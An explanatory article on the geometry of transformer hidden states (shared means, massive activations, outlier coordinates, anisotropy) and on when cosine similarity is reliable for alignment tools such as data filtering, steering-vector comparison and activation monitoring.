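# Is Cosine Similarity Between Model Representations Reliable Enough for Alignment Tools?

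## What does cosine similarity measure, and where do alignment tools use it?

Cosine similarity measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) point in the same direction. Language models turn text into such vectors, and texts with related content often get vectors with similar directions. Cosine similarity is therefore an easily computed proxy for whether two texts, or two internal states of a model, are alike. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, use it in tools that choose training data, compare ways of altering a model and warn about its behaviour. How reliable it is in those tools depends a good deal on which vectors they compare.

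### The vectors inside a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) describes the next steps. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using other vectors in the sequence, so the vector for "bank" after "river" comes to differ from the one for "bank" after "savings". The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the standard design, all of a model's hidden states have the same number of coordinates, d, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. A 40-layer model that reads a 1,000-token document produces 40,000 hidden states, so anyone comparing documents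 has to choose among them or combine them.

At the top of the stack the model has to predict the next token. For this it keeps another vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) set out the calculation. The model takes the inner product (defined below) of the final hidden state h with each unembedding g, which gives every token a score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

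p(token y) = exp(⟨h, g_y⟩) / Σ_k exp(⟨h, g_k⟩)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for real vocabularies and 768 to 8,192 coordinates for each unembedding. Because there are more tokens than coordinates, the unembeddings cannot all be at right angles to one another.

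The formula uses inner products, not cosines, so a vector's length matters as well as its direction. It also covers only the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) stresses this restriction because researchers often apply last-layer results to the middle of a network. A hidden state there affects the output only through all the layers above it.

Many tools need one vector for a whole text. An encoder is a model that produces this vector, whether or not its developers trained it to do so. Pooling combines the text's many hidden states into that one vector. The usual method is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026) mean-pools the hidden states of a prompt and of its translation at every layer, and uses the cosine between the two averages to find where a model begins to handle the languages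 differently.

### Inner product, length and cosine

To take the inner product of two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine divides the inner product by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their inner product is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and each has length √1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

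Doubling the first vector to (2, 1) doubles the inner product but leaves the cosine at 0.8, because cosine ignores length. That is often why cosine is used, but it can discard useful information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tried to tell correct answers from wrong ones by how hidden states move between layers and over time. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, scores based on cosine did much worse than scores based on ordinary distance, and the cosine score for movement over time often fell below chance. Most of the signal in those models was in how far the states moved. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine scores could match or beat the distance scores, so length doesn't always carry the information. A tool can keep length by using a projection, which is the inner product of a hidden state with a direction of length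 1.

The cosine also depends on where the origin is. Adding (3, 3) to both of Nielsen's vectors gives (4, 3.5) and (3.5, 4), which have a cosine of 0.99. The difference between the vectors is still (0.5, −0.5), but both are now further from the origin, so the angle between them is smaller.

### Mean, covariance and principal direction

Real models contain something like the added vector (3, 3), and describing it takes four statistical terms. Suppose a researcher collects n hidden states, h_1 to h_n, from one layer.

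- The mean is their average, μ = (1/n) Σ h_i.
- The variance of coordinate j is its average squared distance from its own mean, (1/n) Σ (h_ij − μ_j)², and the standard deviation is the square root of that.
- The covariance matrix is a table, C = (1/n) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ, with the variances on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for each pair of coordinates that is positive when the two rise and fall together.
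- The principal direction is the direction u of length 1 along which the states vary most, so that uᵀCu is as large as possible.

For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the mean is (2, 2), each coordinate has variance 2/3, and the principal direction is the diagonal, which accounts for all the variance. (Whitening, a proposed repair for the cosine, uses μ and C to even out the variance over all directions.)

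Hidden states are less tidy, but a few directions can still carry most of their variance. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a project to add memory to an existing language model, used a classifier that could not tell "wife" from "brother", whose hidden states had a cosine of 0.99. This prompted an analysis of hidden states for words that name relations, in which the first direction carried 49.3% of the variance and the first three 86.4%. *Prometheus Mind* attributes the classifier's failure to these dominant directions, but the mean is a more likely cause. If a set of vectors all have cosines of 0.97 or more with one another, at least 97% of their total squared length must lie along a single direction from the origin, far more than the 49.3% reported. So the percentages probably describe variation around the mean, which leaves out the shared component that makes the vectors look alike.

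Pooling makes a shared mean count for more. When a tool averages the hidden states of n tokens, the mean μ survives at full strength while the variation around it partly cancels. If the tokens varied independently, with total variance s² over all coordinates, two unrelated texts of n tokens each would have a cosine of roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²/n)

With ‖μ‖² equal to s², that gives 0.5 for single tokens, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the cosine should rise more slowly, but *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves the upward trend for vectors with a shared direction and reproduces it on random vectors without a model. A single token can also inflate the cosine. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair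 of words, including random pairs, until the first position was excluded from the average.

### How high is a chance score?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, because by symmetry each value is as likely as its negative. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector after scaling it to length 1. The squares of that scaled vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Since the cosine averages 0, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

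For random vectors with 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of cosine similarity is 0.036, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses as a reference. With 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016. About 99.7% of random pairs lie within three standard deviations of zero, which is between −0.047 and 0.047 at 4,096 dimensions, so most random pairs are nearly perpendicular.

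A cosine of 0.2 at 4,096 dimensions is nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors, but two vectors may score this high only because they come from the same layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts and got around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 for a Pythia model. The random baseline can show that a score is not due to chance, but not that it reflects meaning.

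A better baseline uses the vectors being studied. *Relevance Supervision* tested whether the step from a human-written passage to a language model's rewrite of it pointed in a consistent direction. The random reference was not enough because encoder vectors are not spread evenly, so the study also flipped the sign of each step at random and recomputed the agreement, repeating this 1,000 times. Flipping removes only the orientation being tested and preserves the length of every step and the geometry of the space.

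### Three kinds of comparison

Alignment tools use the same formula on quite different objects.

Some tools compare whole hidden states, with or without pooling. These states include whatever the layer adds to every text, which in transformers is often a lot. This shared part makes the hidden states point in similar directions, an effect called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports it in models of text, speech and images.

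Other tools compare differences between states. If one state is μ + a and another is μ + b, subtracting them removes the shared mean μ and leaves a − b. Interest in such differences goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as Lee and colleagues recount. Steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, are often differences too, such as the average state on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. For unembeddings, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that cosines between differences can determine which rankings of tokens a model can produce, while cosines between whole unembeddings cannot.

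But subtraction removes only what both states share. If one set of prompts is longer or ruder than the other, the difference vector includes that too. Subtraction can also make unrelated vectors look similar. If a, b and c are deviations of equal length, all at right angles to each other, then a − c and b − c have an inner product of ‖c‖² and each has length √2‖c‖, so their cosine is 0.5. Two steering vectors made by subtracting the same "neutral" average can therefore have a cosine of 0.5, about 32 standard deviations above chance at d = 4,096, even when the behaviours they target are unrelated.

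The remaining tools compare vectors from an encoder trained for comparison. In contrastive training, the encoder receives a text, a related text and a batch of unrelated ones, and learns to score the related text highest under a softmax over the similarity scores. This training shapes the angles between vectors, which makes them a much better starting point than the angles in a model trained to predict tokens. It is still worth checking which similarity score the developers used. *Relevance Supervision* fine-tuned three encoders with the plain inner product, which lets an encoder use vector length as well as direction.

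### Five uses in alignment

- Developers select preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one to teach a model what people want, by how similar the model's representations of the examples are.
- Curators remove duplicates from training data by deleting one of any two texts whose cosine passes a threshold, which can catch rewordings that a search for identical strings would miss.
- Researchers compare steering vectors by the angle between them, to judge whether two of them do the same thing.
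- Engineers put a similarity score into training itself, as a reward or a penalty, so that the model changes in whatever way raises or lowers it.
- Operators monitor a running model by comparing its hidden states with a stored reference and raising an alarm when the cosine crosses a line.

### What makes a score trustworthy?

A reliable score has to track the property the tool needs, not something correlated with it. Even encoders trained for the task can fail to do this. *Relevance Supervision* found that, across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, all five search encoders trained on relevance labels tended to give higher scores to documents with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as more predictable. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the encoders reward fluency itself, because fluent passages may also answer questions better. But the passages marked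 as relevant in the training data were also more fluent than the rest, so the encoders could have learned to reward fluency along with relevance.

The score also has to rank more similar pairs above less similar ones. *Prometheus Mind* reports a cosine of 0.98 for "Paris" and "London", where a medium value was expected, and 0.99 for "wife" and "brother", where a low value was expected. Two word pairs are only anecdotal evidence, but they show how little room there is to rank pairs correctly when every score is near 1.

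Finally, a given cosine similarity has to indicate the same degree of closeness wherever the tool uses it. A threshold of 0.7 would pick out unusually close prompts in the Llama model from *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, but the average pair in the Pythia model would pass it. With mean pooling, the same threshold could also indicate different degrees of closeness for short and long texts.

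Not every tool needs all of this. A filter that keeps the most similar tenth of a dataset can work even if all the scores fall between 0.97 and 0.99, as long as they track the right property and their order is correct. Alarms and duplicate removal at a fixed cutoff need scores that are more spread out.

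## Why do unrelated texts look alike inside a transformer?

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with its context in GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions) and ELMo (an older kind of network). Ethayarajh ran each model on sentences from text-similarity benchmarks, collected the vector of every word at every layer, and took the cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" would be low if any two words scored 0.99, so Ethayarajh also calculated a baseline for each layer, the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts.

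In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had baselines above zero in almost every layer. After Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more alike than words picked at random.

### A shared mean is enough

It takes only one added vector to produce scores like these. Write each hidden state as h = μ + ε, where μ is the shared mean and ε is whatever is particular to that token and its context. Suppose μ has length 30, and every deviation ε has length 10 and is at right angles to μ. Each state then has a squared length of 900 + 100 = 1000. If ρ is the cosine between two deviations, the cosine between the two states is

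cos(h₁, h₂) = (‖μ‖² + ρ‖ε‖²) / (‖μ‖² + ‖ε‖²) = (900 + 100ρ) / 1000

Two unrelated states (ρ = 0) have a cosine similarity of 900/1000 = 0.90, and two related states (ρ = 0.5) have a similarity of 950/1000 = 0.95. Even two states whose deviations point in opposite directions (ρ = −1) have a similarity of 0.80. Subtracting μ from every state changes these similarities to 0, 0.5 and −1, which match ρ.

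So the offset squeezes all scores into the range from 0.8 to 1, and every pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. If the states have equal lengths, the order of the pairs is still correct, because the score always rises with ρ. If the lengths differ, the order can be wrong. For example, if one of two unrelated states has a deviation of length 5 instead of 10, the pair scores 0.936, higher than the 0.93 of a related pair with deviations of length 10 and ρ = 0.3.

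Subtracting a baseline from the score, as Ethayarajh did, gives a different result from subtracting μ from the vectors. The related pair's 0.95 becomes 0.05 instead of 0.5, because the scale is still compressed. In this idealised case, dividing 0.05 by 1 − 0.90 gives the correct 0.5.

### How large is the shared mean?

Researchers often report two numbers. The first is Ethayarajh's baseline, the average cosine over N random pairs of texts or tokens:

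S = (1/N) Σ cos(h(xᵢ), h(yᵢ))

The second is the mean-norm ratio, which divides the length of the average state by the average length of the M states:

MNR = ‖(1/M) Σ hᵢ‖ / ((1/M) Σ ‖hᵢ‖)

When all the states in a set have the same length, their average cosine is the square of the mean-norm ratio, because the average inner product over all pairs is the squared length of the mean. In the example above, the ratio is 30/√1000, or about 0.95, and its square is 0.90, the score of an unrelated pair.

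Real models come close to this. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) took both measurements at every layer of three models trained on code. They used the mean-pooled hidden states of contest programs in 11 programming languages and calculated the cosine on 10,000 random pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the layers, with the squares added.

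| Model | Mean-norm ratio | Square of the ratio | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

Some of this similarity is real, since all the texts are solutions to programming problems. Pooling also accounts for much of it. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that for single tokens in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the shared mean had 0.33 to 0.44 of the average state's length. Squaring that gives a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.19 between random tokens. But averaging 100 independent tokens per text would raise the cosine between unrelated texts to between 0.92 and 0.96.

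The mean also depends on the kind of text the model processes. Tuomi's estimates of the mean from two halves of the same corpus had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99, but the means for prose and code had cosine similarities of only 0.76 to 0.84.

If we scale every hidden state to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is exactly the squared length of the mean, so a high average cosine always implies a shared direction. Godey and colleagues found that in some models the average cosine does not follow the length of the mean before scaling from layer to layer, and concluded that a shared drift does not always explain anisotropy. But hidden states often get longer with depth (about fivefold between layers 2 and 28 in Phi-2), so a longer mean need not make up a larger share of them.

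### Massive activations

Unlike the shared mean, which affects nearly every token, massive activations affect very few, usually just the first one. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, so a massive activation written early stays there until a later block cancels it.

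Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. The early attention blocks turn its state toward a particular direction s. An early feed-forward block then multiplies two projections of the state together, so that for a few coordinates k its output is roughly

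output_k ≈ λ_k ⟨s, h̃⟩²

where h̃ is the state after normalisation and λ_k is very large. Doubling the component along s quadruples the output. In Llama 2 7B this happens in block 4 of 64. The blocks after that typically change these coordinates by a hundredth or a thousandth as much, until block 62 writes nearly opposite values and the spike disappears.

Almost any token produces a spike when it comes first in a text. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary did so. Full stops and line breaks can also produce a spike later on, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

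The first token's values grow just as suddenly in Qwen3-4B. Shi, Wang and colleagues found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) that they increase several hundredfold at layer 7, then barely change from layer to layer or from text to text. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), Qiu, Huang and colleagues measured values above 1,000 at two coordinates of the first token in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

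The spiking coordinates stay in nearly the same proportions to one another and outweigh all the others, so the first tokens of two unrelated texts have a cosine close to 1. This probably explains the near-perfect scores between random words in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*.

A massive activation in the first token need not make ordinary tokens more similar to one another by cosine. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) proves that a massive activation raises anisotropy, which it defines as the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. Let c be the first token's squared length divided by that of all the other tokens together, and let α be the fraction of the others' squared length that lies along the first token's direction. The strongest direction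 then carries at least (c + α)/(c + 1) of the total, which is 90% when c = 9 and α = 0. But cosine similarity ignores length, and only 0.2% of the pairs in a 1,000-token text include the first token, so the average cosine would hardly change.

Averaging a text's token states into one vector brings the problem back, because the first state can outweigh all the others combined. The largest value in one of Qiu and colleagues' own 2-billion-parameter models was about 6,000. In a 100-token text, a first state of length 6,000 adds a vector of length 60 to the average. If the other 99 states each have length 30, together they add a vector of length at most 30.

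### Residual sinks

Qiu and colleagues distinguish massive activations from what they call residual sinks, which are fixed coordinates with unusually large values on nearly every token. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have both. Qwen3-Next, which has an extra gate in its attention blocks, has no prominent massive activations, and the largest value in its hidden states is only 38.5. It still has a residual sink at coordinate 1572, which is consistently larger than all the others.

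GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, shows the same separation for a different reason. The attention weights in a standard transformer must add up to 1, so when no token is useful, much of the weight goes to the first one, and massive activations help make that token a stable target. GPT-OSS has a learned parameter that absorbs the spare weight, so the massive activations disappear, but the residual sinks remain.

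Qiu and colleagues think the sinks control the size of the other coordinates. Before each block, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged, but in (1, 1, 1, 9) the three small coordinates shrink to about 0.22. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In one of their models, most of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the sink coordinate fell as low as 0.004, so the next block received almost nothing from it directly.

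Any tool that reads hidden states before normalisation gets the sink coordinate at full size. If the coordinate's value is nearly constant across texts, it adds to the shared mean. If it varies, it acts as an outlier dimension and can change which texts look most similar.

The shared mean and the outliers also overlap. Cao, Huang and colleagues looked at the largest 0.1% of values in a deep layer of Qwen3-0.6B in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026). The shared mean contributed almost nothing to these values early in training, but late in training it accounted for a median of about 95% of their squared size. At the layer the researchers examined most closely, the mean also had a cosine of about 0.99 with the strongest direction in the data.

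### An attempt to make the outliers unnecessary

A hidden state serves as scratch space for the layers in between, and it also has to hold the result that the model reads out at the end. Massive activations may be a workaround for the conflict between these two uses. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this idea with an architecture called Ledger Residuals, which gives each token two vectors. Layers can write to and erase from the first vector but can only add to the second, and by the end of training the model predicts the next token from the second alone. If the conflict caused massive activations, the second vector should have stayed free of them.

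It didn't, at either 160 million or 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the biggest coordinate of the second vector was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 in a standard transformer. But it was now 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. A sixfold stronger penalty on additions to the second vector raised that ratio to 4.7 instead of removing the outlier.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers do something the model needs, but the experiment does not establish this, because the model may have copied the outlier from the first vector to the second. The second vector gets its content from the first through a learned map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier sat at the same coordinate in both. Vemula also trained an otherwise standard transformer that normalised its queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights.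 That model had a ratio of 6.8 and no concentration on the first token, with about the same perplexity, so a model can do without the first-token spike, at least at this scale.

### Do rare tokens cause it?

The main suspected causes are rare tokens, self-attention and normalisation. Researchers disagree about the cause partly because they treat the token vectors, the shared mean of hidden states and the first-token spikes as one phenomenon.

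The rare-token explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, −log p(t), which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct token t. Its gradient with respect to the unembedding g_i of token i is (p_i − 1)h if i is the correct token and p_i h otherwise. A training step therefore pulls the correct token's vector toward the hidden state h and pushes all the others away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so they are pushed away repeatedly, which was supposed to make the whole vocabulary drift away from the origin.

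But the pushes and the pull cancel under plain gradient descent. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary add up to zero and the average vector cannot move. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes the movement to Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which enlarges the updates for rare tokens, so the updates no longer add up to zero.

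They then trained models with a version of Adam that uses the same scaling for every token. Across nine combinations of model and dataset size, the mean-norm ratio fell from 0.63–0.82 to 0.01–0.03. The correlation between word-vector cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58.

This result is convincing for token embeddings, which also serve as unembeddings in the setup analysed, but it does not carry over to hidden states. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean embedding has a length of only 0.42, while the mean hidden state deep in the network reaches a length of 51. The cosine between the two means is 0.02. Nearly every layer adds a small contribution in a similar direction.

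Token frequency is also related to how far embeddings move during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) compared each token's embedding across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1, so even this effect depends on the model or its training.

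### Is it self-attention?

Godey and colleagues found anisotropy even in models that read characters or bytes, which should mostly avoid it if rare tokens were the whole explanation. The models that work purely with characters or bytes seemed to be even more anisotropic. Every layer of every speech model they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2, whereas most convolutional image networks were close to zero.

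Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy helps attention to focus. An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key. When the average query and the average key point in the same or opposite directions, the scores grow in magnitude and the softmax produces sharper weights. In checkpoints of a BERT-style model, the two averages lined up as training went on, while attention got sharper. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

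Not every transformer makes unrelated texts look alike. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training tunes their final normalisation layer to make them so. This seems to conflict with the high average cosine of the Pythia model in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. The two studies may have used different model sizes, or one may have taken its vectors before that final layer and the other after it. Two of Godey and colleagues' image transformers also had low average cosines.

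Tuomi's experiments suggest that the shared mean comes from the architecture as a whole. In a copy of Phi-2 with random weights, the shared mean was larger than in the trained model and rose from 0.54 to 0.78 of the average state's length over the same layers. One likely reason is that the activation function in the feed-forward blocks produces outputs with a positive average, which the next set of weights turns into nearly the same vector for every token. Tuomi also trained a 160-million-parameter model with its attention outputs fixed at zero, and its feed-forward units still came to depend on the shared mean, though this was a single run.

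Most feed-forward units in Phi-2 are off by default, and the shared mean keeps them off. This dependence is one reason training would preserve the mean. When Tuomi removed the states' component along the mean at layer 10, about nine times as many units fired strongly. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.52, compared with 0.022 when Tuomi subtracted the same amount along a random direction. Subtracting the mean from stored copies of the vectors before comparing them does not affect the running model.

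### Is it normalisation?

Normalisation can leave the shared mean in place. RMSNorm does not subtract a mean. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, works on one vector at a time, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization* (2024) explains, and subtracts the average of that vector's own coordinates. If the shared mean is (3, −3, 0), its coordinates average zero, so LayerNorm would not remove it.

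Normalisation is the best-supported cause of massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the largest activation in the standard one was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block cut this to 520. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut it to 153. A design that normalised block outputs, but on the input side normalised only the queries and keys, cut it to 92. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2, too, the first token's state stops growing out of proportion once the normalisation layers are removed.

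Qiu and colleagues got worse results with the squashing function, which raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by about 0.26. Their standard learning rate was about 14 times that of Sun and colleagues, and the modified model trained successfully only at a much lower rate, so the results may not conflict. When they kept normalisation and added a learned gate after it, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. Training seems to benefit from rescaling the states, and outliers seem to be only one way to do that.

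These experiments explain the spikes on the first token much better than the high cosines between ordinary tokens. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next lack massive activations, but both still have coordinates that are large on nearly every token.

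## When does the distortion change which items count as similar?

For the vectors a = (10, 1, 0), b = (9, 0, 1) and c = (2, 1, 0), the cosine between a and b is 90/(√101 × √82) = 0.989 and the cosine between a and c is 21/(√101 × √5) = 0.934, so b is the closer match to a. Without the first coordinate, a and c are both (1, 0) and b is (0, 1). The closer match to a is then c, with a cosine of 1, compared with 0 for b.

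This reversal happens because the first coordinate varies much more than the other two. Its large size alone would not cause it. If the first coordinate were 10 in all three vectors, a and b would have a cosine of 100/101 = 0.990, and a and c would have a cosine of 1, which is the right order. Uneven variance can therefore change the order of scores, whereas a shared mean mostly moves scores closer together.

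### How much of the cosine comes from one coordinate?

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four transformers from around 2019. They split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

These terms add up to the cosine. For a and b above, the first coordinate contributes the entire 0.989. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate contributed 88% of an average of 0.51. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the largest share from any one coordinate was 3%.

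The average can't show whether a coordinate is constant or varies, so they also deleted the top coordinate and recalculated the cosine for every pair. The new cosines accounted for 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in XLNet's last layer (r² = 0.028) and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT (r² = 0.046). In those layers, a single coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike.

Two layers can be similar on one measurement and very different on the other. A single coordinate contributed 79% of the average cosine in BERT's layer 2 and 82% in layer 10, but after its removal r² was 0.58 in layer 2 and only 0.12 in layer 10. Removing only one coordinate can also fail to reveal the distortion. In GPT-2's last layer, r² was still 0.82 without the top coordinate but fell to 0.23 without the top three.

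Many of these coordinates take unusual values on full stops or on the first token of the input, so a high cosine similarity may mean only that both tokens are full stops.

### Do these coordinates matter to the model?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models rely mainly on the few coordinates that dominate the cosine, in which case the cosine might still be a fair summary. They set each coordinate to zero in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Across the models, removing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but by much less than its share of the cosine would suggest.

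The experiment zeroed the coordinate at the output of the normalisation step, so in the last layer the coordinate had already affected the scale of all the others. If outliers help to control that scale, as Qiu and colleagues think, this experiment would not detect it. It does show that the model makes little use of the coordinate's own value at that point, which is the value that enters the cosine.

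Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models' cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation improved the agreement in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have exceptionally high variance. This fits the three-vector example, because subtracting the mean doesn't reduce the first coordinate's variance.

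Newer models differ widely in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas it takes hundreds in models without them. So neither the extreme figures for XLNet and BERT nor the reassuring one for Llama can be assumed to hold for any given current model.

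### Which encoders are at risk?

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) examines when another simple measure does better than cosine. The study used 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten had contrastive training, and nine were plain language models such as GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The study tested them on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three have human similarity ratings, two mark which pairs are paraphrases, and two mark whether one sentence follows from the other.

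Parupudi scored each of 19 similarity measures by Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two rankings of the sentence pairs, one by the measure and one by the human label. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Squeezing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result, so Spearman correlation directly tests whether cosine ranks pairs correctly.

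An encoder counted as uneven if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. (With 768 coordinates, an equal share would be 0.13%.) The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on the nine uneven encoders and 0.001 on the ten even ones. Picking the best alternative separately for each encoder and dataset overstates their advantage, but replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so that a value of 6,000 counts only as the largest of 768, still gained 0.053 on the uneven encoders. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, gained 0.028.

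These gains have little to do with vector length. Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand changed the average gain by less than 0.001, and the plain inner product, which uses length, was the worst of the 19 measures on the uneven encoders.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate | Best gain over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.148 |
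| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.907 | 10.1% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.051 | 0.4% | −0.001 |

The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain well across the 19 encoders, with a correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86. The average cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. That average is higher in E5-large (0.70) than in Qwen2.5-7B, but cosine works well on E5-large because its largest coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the same sentences for three encoders that perform about equally well in practice.

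Parupudi's diagnostic depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged but changes the variance of each coordinate, so the diagnostic could miss a dominant direction that lies diagonally across many coordinates. The share of variance along the first principal direction does not depend on the axes, and it predicted the gain almost as well, with a correlation of 0.94.

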